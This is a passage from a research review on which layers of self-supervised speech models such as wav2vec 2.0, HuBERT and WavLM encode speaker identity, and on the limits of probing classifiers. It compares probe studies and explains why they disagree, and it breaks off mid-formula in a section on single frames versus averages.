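# Where self-supervised speech models encode speaker identity, and how far probing classifiers can be trusted

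## Self-supervised speech models, speaker identity and probes

A self-supervised speech model is a neural network that learns from unlabelled audio, usually by predicting parts of the signal hidden during training. Engineers build speech recognisers, speaker-recognition systems and emotion classifiers on top of such models because recorded speech is plentiful while transcribed or annotated speech is scarce. Three openly available families, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, appeared in 2020 and 2021, and researchers in 2026 still use them to study what speech models encode.

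The internal activations of self-supervised speech models contain information about who is speaking. Researchers establish this by training probes, which are small classifiers, to identify the speaker from those activations. Probing does not show whether the model itself uses that information, which is harder to determine.

### One utterance through wav2vec 2.0

Five seconds of speech, sampled at the usual rate of 16,000 measurements per second, is a list of 80,000 numbers. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) rescales this list to zero mean and unit variance, then passes it through a convolutional encoder, a stack of seven blocks of filters that slide along the signal. The first block moves five samples at a time and each of the other six moves two steps at a time, so the encoder produces one vector every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each vector depends on 400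 samples, or 25 milliseconds of sound. The five seconds of speech yield 249 frames, each a vector of 512 numbers, which a linear map widens to 768.

*A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) calls this stage layer 0. Twelve transformer layers follow. Each takes in 249 vectors and outputs 249 new ones of the same size, and an operation called self-attention lets the new vector for any frame draw on the vectors of all the other frames. The vector a layer produces for a frame is that frame's representation at that layer. Counting layer 0, a researcher can choose from thirteen sets of vectors for these five seconds, about 2.5 million numbers in all.

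Self-attention matters a good deal for speaker identity because it lets a frame's vector reflect the whole utterance. At layer 0, the vector reflects only 25 milliseconds of sound, which is too short to reveal speaking rate. From layer 1 upwards, the vector of a single frame can contain traces of speaking rate because it can draw on the other frames.

The model just described is the Base size, with about 95 million parameters. The Large size has 24 transformer layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the largest HuBERT has 48 layers and vectors of 1,280. Layer 12 is therefore the top layer of the Base model but a quarter of the way up the largest HuBERT.

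### Training targets and checkpoints

During training, wav2vec 2.0 masks about 49% of the frames before they reach the transformer, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, by putting the same learned vector in place of each. A separate module takes the encoder's original output for a masked frame and rounds it to one of at most 102,400 codes. The transformer's output for that frame, *c*, should then lie closer to the true code vector *q* than to 100 distractors. With sim for cosine similarity, the loss is

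−log [ exp(sim(*c*, *q*)/0.1) / Σ exp(sim(*c*, *q′*)/0.1) ],

where the sum runs over the true code and all the distractors. A second, smaller term in the loss encourages the model to spread its choices evenly over the codes.

The distractors come from other masked frames of the same utterance, so the right answer and the wrong ones share the constant traits of the voice, which should therefore do little to help the model tell them apart. When Baevski and colleagues drew half of the distractors from other utterances, the word error rate after fine-tuning rose from 7.97% to 8.79%, probably, they suggest, because such candidates are easy to distinguish. When they left out the rounding, the model picked the right target more often in training (78% of the time, up from 62%), but its word error rate rose to 8.58%. They suggest that unrounded targets retain speaker and background detail, which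 makes the task too easy. That is plausible for details that change during an utterance, but it is harder to see how a voice quality shared by all the candidates could help the model identify the right one. The experiment measured only accuracy and word errors, not what the targets contained.

HuBERT has the same architecture, but its training replaces the choice among candidates with ordinary classification. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) sort all frames of the training audio into 100 clusters by their mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard short description of the spectrum, and train the model to predict the cluster number of each masked frame. To get better labels, they then cluster the vectors from layer 6 of this model into 500 groups and train a second model on those. The clusters roughly match speech sounds, although the clustering algorithm is given no information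 about the sounds of English.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, use the same kind of training target as HuBERT but change the input. They mix background noise or part of a second utterance into some of the training utterances, covering less than half of each, and train the model to predict the cluster labels of the original speech. When two voices overlap, the model can do this only by distinguishing the main speaker from the other. Chen and colleagues designed the task partly to preserve speaker identity, because they thought earlier methods "do not sufficiently enforce speaker discrimination". They also expanded the training audio from 60,000 hours of audiobooks to 94,000 hours that include podcasts, YouTube videos and European Parliament recordings.

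None of the three procedures uses speaker labels. Even WavLM's mixing draws the second utterance at random from the same training batch, regardless of speaker. If a probe finds speaker identity in one of these models, the information is there because the layers kept it from the audio or because it helped to predict hidden frames. The probe's score alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

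A checkpoint is one released set of model weights, and a single model name can cover several. A pretrained checkpoint has had only the training described above. To turn it into a speech recogniser, Baevski and colleagues add a randomly initialised output layer on top and continue training on transcribed speech, with characters as the targets. They train only the output layer for the first 10,000 updates, then train the transformer as well. The convolutional encoder keeps its pretrained weights, so the pretrained checkpoint and the recogniser share an encoder but can differ in every transformer layer. A recogniser should produce the same text whoever is speaking, so there is reason to expect this second round of training to weaken speaker information in the upper layers.

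In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) compare three checkpoints of wav2vec 2.0: the pretrained one, the one for speech recognition, and one they fine-tuned themselves to identify speakers. Because all three are called "wav2vec 2.0", a result about speaker identity means little without the name of the checkpoint.

### What makes a voice recognisable

Phoneticians describe speech as the product of a source and a filter. The source is the vibration of the vocal folds, whose rate listeners hear as pitch, and the filter is the vocal tract, whose length and shape determine which frequencies it strengthens. These frequencies are called formants. Wu and Cai (2026) explain in *Speaker effects in language comprehension* that men typically have longer and thicker vocal folds and longer vocal tracts than women, which give them lower pitch and generally lower formants. But anatomy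 does not fully determine how a person sounds. Sex-specific habits of articulation may account for part of the difference between the speech of boys and girls, and transgender women can raise their pitch and adjust their resonance despite anatomical constraints.

Other habits have little to do with sex or gender. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) lists rhythm, pronunciation, individual patterns of articulation and the way a speaker links words. Some of these cues are present in nearly every frame, while others become apparent only over a whole sentence.

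People often call these cues a "voiceprint", by analogy with fingerprints. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject the analogy because, although a voice carries information about its speaker, it varies with age, emotion, speaking style and recording channel, and no evidence shows that each person has a stable and unique pattern. They also describe a 1962 report by Lawrence Kersta that examiners had identified speakers correctly 99.65% of the time by comparing spectrograms, which are pictures of sound energy over time and frequency. The examiners chose from a closed set of speakers and compared isolated words from recordings made around the same time. Forensic scientists have since rejected the method. The high score showed only that people could tell those speakers apart under those conditions, and a probe's score is limited in the same way.

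Speaker recognition covers two tasks. Speaker identification means choosing which of a fixed set of known speakers produced an utterance. Speaker verification means deciding whether an utterance matches a claimed speaker, who need not have appeared in training. Most probing studies use identification, which is easier to set up. *VoxCeleb* (Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman, 2017) introduced a dataset that supports both tasks, with more than 100,000 utterances by 1,251 celebrities from YouTube interviews and other videos. *VoxCeleb2* (Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman, 2018) followed with over a million utterances from more than 6,000 speakers.

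For identification, Nagrani and colleagues trained a network on all 1,251 people and tested it on one held-out video of each. It named the right person 80.5% of the time. For verification, they kept the 40 people whose names begin with E out of training. The equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was 7.8%. By 2021, a verification system built on WavLM Large had reduced this to between 0.4% and 1% on VoxCeleb's test lists.

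The other dataset that recurs in this literature is LibriSpeech, which OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus* page describes as about 1,000 hours of read English from volunteers' audiobooks. Baevski and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues pretrained their Base models on 960 hours of it, so probing studies on LibriSpeech often use recordings that were in the model's pretraining data. According to the corpus documentation, a copy of which is hosted on DagsHub, each speaker belongs to exactly one of the official subsets. A speaker probe trained on the official training set therefore can't identify the speakers in the official test set, because none of them appear in its training data. Researchers instead make their own split within one subset. Shen and colleagues, for instance, divide the 100-hour training subset 80:20 so that every speaker appears in both parts.

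### The linear probe

The method goes back to work on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wanted to follow how an image classifier's features change from one layer to the next. They took the vector *h* that a layer produces and trained a separate classifier on it,

*f*(*h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*).

The matrix *W* has one row for each class. Multiplying it by *h* gives a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* for each class, and adding the offsets *b* gives the class scores. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, while the model underneath stays frozen. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. The training problem is convex, so a probe cannot get stuck in a local minimum, and a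 poor score points to the features or to too little data rather than to a bad starting point.

Such a probe measures linear separability, or how well flat boundaries in the space of vectors can divide the classes, which is narrower than information. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it cannot contain more information about the input than that layer did. But linear separability can still increase. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error in naming the object fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, and almost never rose between blocks. The layers had rearranged the existing information into a form that a weighted sum could pick out.

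The same reasoning holds for speech. The waveform already contains everything a model can extract from it about the speaker, so a study that "locates" speaker identity in some layer has found where it is easy to read out. Similarly, a failed linear probe does not show that the information is gone. Alain and Bengio also found that random layers can help a probe. In a small, untrained digit-recognition network, probe error fell from 8% to 2% within the first layers. A good probe score therefore does not prove that the model learned anything, which is one reason later researchers added controls.

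Suppose a researcher wants to probe layer 6 of a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 for speaker identity, using 50 utterances from each of 40 speakers. She runs all 2,000 utterances through the model and averages the layer's vectors over the frames of each utterance, which gives one vector of 768 numbers per utterance. She trains the probe on 40 utterances from each speaker and keeps the other ten for testing. The probe has 40 × 768 weights and 40 offsets, 30,760 numbers in total, and training adjusts them so that the probe assigns a high probability to the correct speaker.

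Blind guessing would be right one time in 40, an accuracy of 2.5%. If the probe gets 300 of the 400 test utterances right, its accuracy is 75%, thirty times chance. The researcher then trains a new probe on each of the other layers and plots the thirteen accuracies as a curve.

Chance is a low standard for a probe. The number of correct answers in 400 random guesses has a standard deviation of about three, so a probe that got only 20 right would convincingly beat chance while misidentifying the speaker 95% of the time. If some speakers had contributed more utterances than others, 2.5% would also be the wrong baseline, because a probe could do better by always predicting the most frequent speaker.

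Actual studies depart from this recipe in ways that change the scores. Shen and colleagues probe single frames instead of averaging them. Chiu and colleagues average, but their probe has a hidden layer of 500 units, so it is not linear and can detect patterns that no weighted sum would reveal. They acknowledge that the more powerful the probe, the harder it is to tell whether its success comes from the representation or from the probe itself.

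Three claims about speaker identity are easy to confuse. Speaker identity is decodable from a layer if a probe predicts it from that layer's vectors better than a stated baseline, such as the 2.5% in the example. It contributes to the representation to the extent that it explains variance in those vectors that the other properties considered, such as the speech sound being spoken, do not explain. The model uses it if changing the speaker information inside the model changes the result of a specified later computation, such as the words a speech recogniser outputs.

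## Which layers speaker identity can be read from

Speaker identity is usually easiest to read from the early or early-middle layers of a self-supervised speech model, and harder to read nearer the top. The broadest evidence comes from Chiu and colleagues, who compared eleven pretrained checkpoints on the same recordings. Other researchers have used different recordings and probes, and two used no trained probe. They mostly agree about the early peak, but less about the last few layers.

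### Eleven models on the same recordings

The eleven checkpoints come from four families: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and UniSpeech-SAT. UniSpeech-SAT resembles HuBERT but adds a pretraining task meant to make the model sensitive to differences between speakers. The recordings come from TextrolSpeech, which has more than 330 hours of English by 1,327 speakers, most of it audiobooks and studio readings. For each layer, Chiu and colleagues trained their one-hidden-layer probe to name the speaker from the utterance's averaged vector, a task in which random guessing would be right about once in 1,300 tries.

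The table lists the layer where each model's test accuracy peaked, with that layer's validation and test accuracy. Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional encoder.

| Model | Transformer layers | Peak layer | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 12 | 9 | 81.6% | 87.0% |
| HuBERT-Base | 12 | 4 | 71.7% | 78.5% |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Base | 12 | 0 | 81.3% | 84.0% |
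| UniSpeech-SAT-Base-Plus | 12 | 0 | 77.9% | 76.0% |
| WavLM-Base | 12 | 0 | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| WavLM-Base-Plus | 12 | 0 | 83.6% | 83.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 24 | 5 | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| HuBERT-Large | 24 | 3 | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Large | 24 | 4 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| WavLM-Large | 24 | 4 | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| HuBERT-XLarge | 48 | 7 | 95.5% | 96.0% |

The five larger models peak in the first quarter of their layers. The smaller ones vary more. HuBERT-Base peaks at layer 4, wav2vec 2.0 Base at layer 9, and the other four at layer 0.

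For these four models, the peak at layer 0 means that no transformer layer made the speaker easier for this probe to identify. Each layer-0 vector covers only 25 milliseconds of sound, but averaging the vectors over an utterance produces something like a long-term average spectrum, which depends on the speaker's pitch and vocal tract.

A model's size affects its score more than its family does. On the validation set, the larger models score between 94.9% and 98.6%, and the smaller ones between 71.7% and 83.6%. Extra training audio does not seem to explain the gap. WavLM-Base-Plus has the same architecture as WavLM-Base and about a hundred times as much training audio, but it scores only 1.8 points higher, and the same change lowers UniSpeech-SAT's score by 3.4 points. The larger models have more layers and parameters, and they also give the probe longer vectors. Chiu and colleagues did not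 test which of these differences matters.

They also probed five existing networks trained specifically to recognise speakers. These scored between 98.0% and 98.4% on the validation set, about level with layer 4 of WavLM-Large, whose pretraining used no speaker labels.

### Why the validation column is more reliable

The test set contains only 200 utterances. If a probe's true accuracy is *p* and the test set has *n* utterances, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

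√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

For an accuracy of 85% on 200 utterances, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 5 points either way. A layer that scores 87% may be no better than one that scores 83%. The validation set has 23,603 utterances, which reduces the margin to about half a point. It also covers far more speakers, since 200 utterances can include at most 200 of the 1,327.

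The small test set also makes the peak layers uncertain, because Chiu and colleagues chose them by test accuracy. The highest of thirteen noisy scores is likely to be inflated by chance. That may be why HuBERT-Base scores 78.5% on the test set at its chosen layer but only 71.7% on the validation set, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty. For WavLM-Large, the probe at layer 4 identified all 200 test speakers correctly. Any other layer with a perfect score would have tied with it, so the result is best taken to mean that the peak is somewhere in the early layers. The validation accuracies in the table are reliable for the chosen layers, but another layer might have scored higher on the validation set.

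### Learned layer weights

A different kind of evidence comes from SUPERB, a benchmark that tests speech models on 15 tasks, including speaker identification on VoxCeleb's 1,251 celebrities. As Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, the benchmark keeps the speech model frozen and trains a small task-specific network on a mixture of all its layers. If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the vectors that the *n* layers produce for one frame, the small network receives

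*h̃* = α₁*h*₁ + α₂*h*₂ + … + αₙ*h*ₙ,

where the weights α are at least zero and add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights together with the small network, separately for each task. The weights for speaker identification can therefore differ from those for phoneme recognition, the task of transcribing speech as a string of speech sounds.

The benchmark's classifier identified celebrities much more accurately from the weighted sum of layers than from the last layer alone. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 75.2% for wav2vec 2.0 Base and from 64.8% to 81.4% for HuBERT-Base. The last layer is clearly a poor place to read the speaker from, although even 45.6% is several hundred times better than guessing among 1,251 people.

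Researchers often use the layer weights to infer where a model encodes each kind of information. Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024) did this for WavLM-Large in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*. The weight fell mainly on layers up to 12 of 24 for the speaker tasks, and on later layers for recognising phonemes and the speaker's intent. This is compatible with the peak at layer 4 that Chiu and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence because a layer can have a large weight without being informative.

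One reason is that layers differ in scale. Suppose the vectors of layer A are a hundred times smaller than those of layer B. For the two to contribute equally to the sum, A needs a weight of about 0.99 and B about 0.01, even if they are equally informative. In the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, Yang and colleagues noticed that the last layer has much smaller values than the other layers and receives an extremely large weight. Yet when they tested the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 on its own, they found little useful information in it.

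Redundancy between layers causes a similar problem. If layers 8 and 9 held identical vectors, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would produce the same sum as weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and training would not favour either. Real neighbouring layers are similar, though not identical. Ashihara and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to compare how different layers of WavLM arrange the same set of utterances, and found that adjacent layers were the most alike. A weight assigned to layer 12 might therefore have worked almost as well at layer 10.

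Yang and colleagues tested how well the weights track accuracy. They rescaled every layer to remove the differences in size, then trained a separate classifier on every second layer of wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT-Large. For speaker identification, the rank correlation between a layer's weight and its accuracy was 0.49. The weights were therefore somewhat informative, but the most accurate layer didn't have the largest weight in either model. The researchers recommend testing each layer separately instead.

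Yang and colleagues' results also show how much a speaker score depends on how the classifier was trained. Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, raised HuBERT-Base from 67.4% to 81.4%. Ashihara and colleagues ran the same benchmark task with the same software and got 66.6% for HuBERT-Base, close to Yang and colleagues' score at the default learning rate. But they got 62.2% for WavLM-Base, where Yang and colleagues report 84.5%, so the two papers rank the models in opposite order. The learning rate is the most likely cause, and it also affects comparisons between layers. Chiu and colleagues trained every probe at one learning rate for a single pass through the data, about 208 updates, so their scores partly measure how quickly a probe learns from each layer.

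### Other recordings, and no trained probe

For the larger models, the early peak hardly moves when the dataset and training recipe change, which suggests that it isn't a product of either one. Elbanna (2023), in the master's thesis *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans*, used 100 VoxCeleb speakers, half of them women, put all the vectors on a common scale, and trained a linear classifier instead of one with a hidden layer. The best layer was 4 of 24 for wav2vec 2.0 and 7 of 48 for HuBERT. Chiu and colleagues found layers 5 and 7 for models of the same sizes. For data2vec, which has the same architecture as wav2vec 2.0 but a different training target, Elbanna's best layer was 3 of 24.

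Elbanna ran the classifier only once per layer, so a difference of one layer isn't meaningful. But the general pattern, a rise to an early peak followed by a fall, also appeared on TIMIT, a different corpus. The fall can be steep. With a linear classifier on all 1,251 VoxCeleb speakers, the best HuBERT layer reached 89.7%, while the final layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec did worse than ordinary spectrograms.

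When Yang and colleagues describe the *middle* layers as the best for speaker identification, they are comparing it with other tasks. Removing noise from a recording worked best with the lowest layers, speaker identification with the middle layers, and phoneme recognition with the highest. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a simpler measurement, the correlation between measured characteristics of a voice and single dimensions of each layer. Across wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, most characteristics correlated best somewhere in layers 1 to 10 and less well in later layers.

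All of these methods fit something to speaker labels or measurements. Li and Lee (2026) compared layers without any fitting in *INSPIRE*, a benchmark for searching collections of speech. In their speaker test, a system receives a recording of one of 80 speakers and has to find two other recordings by the same person among 3,082. Some of the wrong answers are the same sentence read by someone else. For HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large, Li and Lee ranked the recordings by the cosine similarity of their vectors to the query's. Performance peaked in the lower to middle layers and then declined.

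Even at the last layer, the top ten results for WavLM-Large contained 17.5% of the correct recordings and those for HuBERT-Large contained 11.9%, against 0.35% for a random ranking. Across the 80 queries, that is 28 and 19 recordings out of 160, so the difference between the two models is small, but both are well above chance.

Retrieval of this kind is a harder test than probing. A trained probe can use a few informative directions in the vector and ignore the rest, whereas cosine similarity counts every direction. Retrieval therefore finds the right speaker only if the voice accounts for a good part of the similarity between two vectors. The decline in the deeper layers might mean that the words spoken dominate the similarity there, while a trained probe could still identify the speaker.

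Where speaker identity is found within the vectors also changes from layer to layer. In *INSIDESSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) trained linear probes on LibriSpeech and found the usual decline in speaker accuracy with depth. For each layer of wav2vec 2.0 Base and WavLM-Base, they also trained a decoder to rebuild an utterance's spectrogram from that layer's vectors. They then gave each decoder the vectors of every other layer and measured how much the rebuilt voice still resembled the original speaker.

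Decoders trained on one layer often worked on nearby layers, but they preserved the voice across a narrower range of layers than the words. Decoders trained on deep layers also worked better on earlier layers than decoders trained on early layers did on deeper ones. Plotting probe accuracy by layer doesn't show these differences, because researchers train a new probe for each layer. Two layers can give the same accuracy but encode speaker identity differently, so a probe trained on layer 4 might fail on layer 9.

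### The return of the speaker in some last layers

In most of the models that Chiu and colleagues tested, speaker identification accuracy falls steadily from the middle layers to the top. In some of the Large and XLarge models, it rises again in the final layers. They call this rise unexpected, since the common view was that the final layers suppress speaker information and keep the words.

Independent evidence suggests that the last layers of a large model can represent acoustic detail again. Ashihara and colleagues compared the layers of WavLM-Large and found that layers 13 to 22 differed from both the layers near the input and those near the output. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which the later layers of pretrained models came to resemble the first ones again, as if the network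 were rebuilding its input. Fine-tuning for speech recognition removed this resemblance. If acoustic detail returns near the output, some information about the speaker's voice could return with it.

Other results do not show speaker information returning in the final layers. Yang and colleagues found the speaker harder to read in the final layers of HuBERT-Large, although they tested only every second layer and could have missed a rise confined to one. Li and Lee describe only a decline for HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large. Their method might miss information that a trained probe can find, so their result is weak evidence against a return.

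Scale could also explain part of the rise. The last layer of a Large model outputs much smaller values than the other layers, and Chiu and colleagues do not report rescaling the vectors before training their probes. The probes were trained for only about 208 updates at a fixed learning rate, so a difference in scale alone could make a layer easier or harder to learn from. Rescaling the vectors and training the probes until they stopped improving would help show whether scale contributed to the rise.

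Studies disagree about how well speaker identity can be read from the last layers of wav2vec 2.0. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025), for example, reports speaker accuracy that consistently peaks in the early layers and sometimes also in the final one.

### Do the training targets explain the decline?

The usual explanation for the decline is that pretraining favors phonetic content at the top of the network, because the training loss depends on the last layer's output. HuBERT and WavLM use that output to predict clusters that roughly match speech sounds, and wav2vec 2.0 uses it to choose among candidates that share the same voice. Speaker information doesn't directly help much with either choice, but it may help in lower layers, where the model has to identify which sound a particular voice is making. On this view,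 the early layers retain speaker information because it is useful there or has not yet been discarded, while the late layers mainly encode the sounds.

Elbanna proposes this explanation and cites an experiment with reversed speech as evidence. A classifier trained to recognise speakers from normal recordings did worse on the same recordings played backwards, for wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec. Elbanna infers that these models encode the order of speech sounds. But accuracy also fell for the output of the convolutional encoder, where the order of speech sounds cannot explain the drop, because each vector covers only 25 milliseconds and the pooling over the utterance ignores order. A more likely cause is that the encoder's filters respond differently to a reversed waveform, which has little to do with training targets.

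Herron and colleagues provide a better test because they changed the training goal but kept the starting model the same. They fine-tuned one copy each of pretrained wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM to transcribe speech and another to identify speakers, then probed every layer on short voice commands. Speaker identity, sex and age remained much more readable in the later layers of the copies trained to identify speakers than in those of the copies trained to transcribe. Dialect and native-speaker status remained readable after both kinds of training. Herron and colleagues suggest that these traits survive because they affect how speech maps onto text.

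This shows that a training goal can produce the pattern, which partly supports the explanation. But fine-tuning uses labelled data and starts from a network whose layers are already organised, so the result does not establish that the pretraining goal produced the pattern in the original models.

Ashihara and colleagues studied two networks trained from the beginning to represent speakers. One learned from speaker labels, and the other learned without labels by matching its outputs for different excerpts of the same utterance. In both, the weights for phoneme recognition were largest at the first block of layers, the reverse of WavLM, as the explanation predicts. However, the two networks also differ from WavLM in architecture and size (15 million parameters against 315 million), and the evidence again consists of layer weights. Ashihara and colleagues corrected these weights for the scale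 of a projection they had to add to each layer, but the problem of redundancy remains.

Other comparisons fit less well. The data2vec model is trained to reproduce continuous vectors, averaged from the upper layers of a second "teacher" network, rather than phonetic clusters. If training on clusters caused the loss of speaker information, data2vec should retain more of it than HuBERT does, but Yang and colleagues found that it suppressed speaker information more strongly than any other model they tested layer by layer. In one late layer of data2vec Large, speaker accuracy on VoxCeleb was 7.4%, while the phoneme error rate was only 2.6%. The explanation still works if the teacher's upper layers are mostly phonetic, but how they became so would also need explaining.

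The pretraining of WavLM and UniSpeech-SAT was meant to reward telling speakers apart, but there is little sign that it keeps the speaker readable into later layers. Chiu and colleagues found that speaker information peaks at layer 0 in the Base versions of both models, compared with layer 4 in HuBERT-Base. In the Large models, the peaks all lie between layers 3 and 5, whatever the training task. Yang and colleagues also report that the layers of WavLM-Large behave much like those of HuBERT-Large. The high scores of WavLM-Large suggest that mixing in a second voice during pretraining may raise the overall level of speaker information, but WavLM-Large was also trained on more varied audio than HuBERT-Large.

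The training target also does not explain why speaker information reappears in the top layers of some large models. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda attribute the decline in speaker information to a gradual shift from acoustic detail to meaning, but acknowledge that their measurements do not establish causes.

Establishing a cause would require pretraining the same network several times with different targets. He, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations* with S-JEPA, a model whose target for each hidden frame is a set of probabilities over 100 clusters. In the altered version, they left the most likely cluster in place and shuffled the remaining probabilities among the other 99. Everything else stayed the same, including the starting weights and the order of the training data.

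He and colleagues trained three pairs of models, one in each pair with the original pretraining targets and the other with slightly changed ones. Linear probes recognised speech sounds slightly better in the models with the original targets, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points. Those models also retained more detail about how the spectrum changes over time. The small change in targets was therefore enough to alter what a probe could read. But the researchers used only 20 hours of speech and six-layer networks, averaged their results over the top three layers, and did not probe for the speaker.

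## Why studies of wav2vec 2.0 disagree about its last layers

Four studies probed every layer of the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 for speaker identity and reached different conclusions about its last layers. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the late layers did worse than those of an untrained network. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues) found the highest accuracy around layers 2 to 4, a dip in layers 5 to 9, and sometimes a second peak in the final layer. Chiu and colleagues put the peak at layer 9, while Shen and colleagues got by far their best result from layer 12.

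### How the four studies differ

| Study | Model as named | Input to the probe | Speakers | Probe | Data split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues | base-960h | Single frames | 40 (LibriSpeech dev-clean) | Logistic regression, linear | Half of each speaker's utterances for training, half for testing |
| Gubian and colleagues | wav2vec2-base, plus French, Mandarin and Vietnamese models | Average over one speech sound | 40 per language (dev-clean for English) | Linear, five passes through the data | Speech sounds sampled at random: 25,000 for training, 10,000 for testing |
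| Chiu and colleagues | Wav2vec 2.0-Base | Average over the utterance | 1,327 (TextrolSpeech) | One hidden layer of 500 units, one pass | Utterances split 90:10 at random, plus 200 test utterances |
| Shen and colleagues | wav2vec2-base | Single frames, at most 15 per utterance | About 250 (LibriSpeech train-clean-100) | Ridge classifier, linear | 80:20 at random, in equal proportion for each speaker |

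Shen and colleagues report how accurately a ridge classifier identifies the speaker and the phone (speech sound) from each layer. A ridge classifier fits its weighted sums by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each speaker or phone, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Layer | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
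| 0 | 43.7% | 39.9% |
| 1 | 58.5% | 44.0% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 50.1% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 69.7% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| 7 | 47.3% | 69.0% |
| 8 | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 65.5% |
| 11 | 64.3% | 43.3% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

The 30-point jump from layer 11 to layer 12 is too large to be sampling noise. The test set has about 46,000 frames, which would give a standard error of roughly 0.2 points if the frames were independent. Frames from one utterance are not independent, so the true standard error is larger, but still far below 30 points.

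Up to layer 8, these figures match the early peak and subsequent dip that Gubian and colleagues describe, and both groups used the wav2vec2-base checkpoint. The results that conflict are the very low accuracy that Mohamed and colleagues found in the late layers, the peak at layer 9 in Chiu and colleagues' results, and the 94.5% at layer 12.

The 94.5% looks unusual compared with other evidence. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda also trained linear speaker probes on train-clean-100, and accuracy fell in the deeper layers. *Exploring wav2vec 2.0 on speaker verification and language identification* (2020) plots layers 1, 6 and 12 of a pretrained model in two dimensions, and the speakers separate most clearly at layer 1. Such plots are weak evidence, since a linear probe can separate speakers in 768 dimensions even if they overlap in two.

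### Did Mohamed and colleagues probe a speech recogniser?

Facebook released two checkpoints with similar names. *wav2vec2-base* has only been pretrained. The model card for *Wav2Vec2-Base-960h* describes it as "pretrained and fine-tuned on 960 hours of Librispeech", and Shen and colleagues list it as a speech-recognition model. PyTorch's documentation likewise describes the *WAV2VEC2_ASR_BASE_960H* weights as fine-tuned for speech recognition.

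Mohamed and colleagues label both their wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec models "base-960h". Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec checkpoints with that label are fine-tuned for speech recognition. These are the two models whose late layers did worse than the untrained network. The label for their HuBERT model, "base-ls960", belongs to a checkpoint that has only been pretrained.

If they did use the two speech recognisers, the low accuracy in the late layers would be unsurprising. Shen and colleagues compared the pretrained and speech-recognition checkpoints of wav2vec 2.0, using the same recordings and the same kind of probe. Accuracy at identifying speakers rose towards the last layers of the pretrained checkpoint, apart from the dip in the middle, but fell towards the last layers of the speech-recognition checkpoint.

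But Mohamed and colleagues call all their models pretrained, and "base-960h" could be shorthand for a Base model pretrained on 960 hours of speech. Their paper and conference poster don't specify which model they meant. The use of a fine-tuned checkpoint is a hypothesis until someone confirms it from the model identifier in the script that extracted the vectors.

The phone results of Mohamed and colleagues look more like those of a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 than one fine-tuned for speech recognition. In their wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec models, phone accuracy was highest in the late middle layers, whereas in HuBERT and WavLM it stayed high to the end. Shen and colleagues found that phone accuracy drops in the final layers of the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 but stays high in the version fine-tuned for speech recognition. *What Can an Accent Identifier Learn?* (2023) also reports that this kind of fine-tuning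 raised the phonetic content of layers 9 to 12.

A model can do worse than an untrained network without being fine-tuned. Gubian and colleagues tested a French model that had only been pretrained, and its speaker accuracy in layers 11 and 12 was lower than that of a network with random weights. Data2vec also seems to lose speaker information without fine-tuning, since Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that speaker accuracy fell in the deeper layers of pretrained models, including data2vec.

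The checkpoint hypothesis also does not explain all of the disagreement. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda describe their wav2vec 2.0 as a pretrained model, yet they found a decline on the same recordings where Shen and colleagues found a rise.

### Single frames and averages

The vector for one frame reflects both the speaker and the sound being spoken. As a simplification, suppose the vector at time *t* is

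*x*ₜ = *s* + *p*ₜ,

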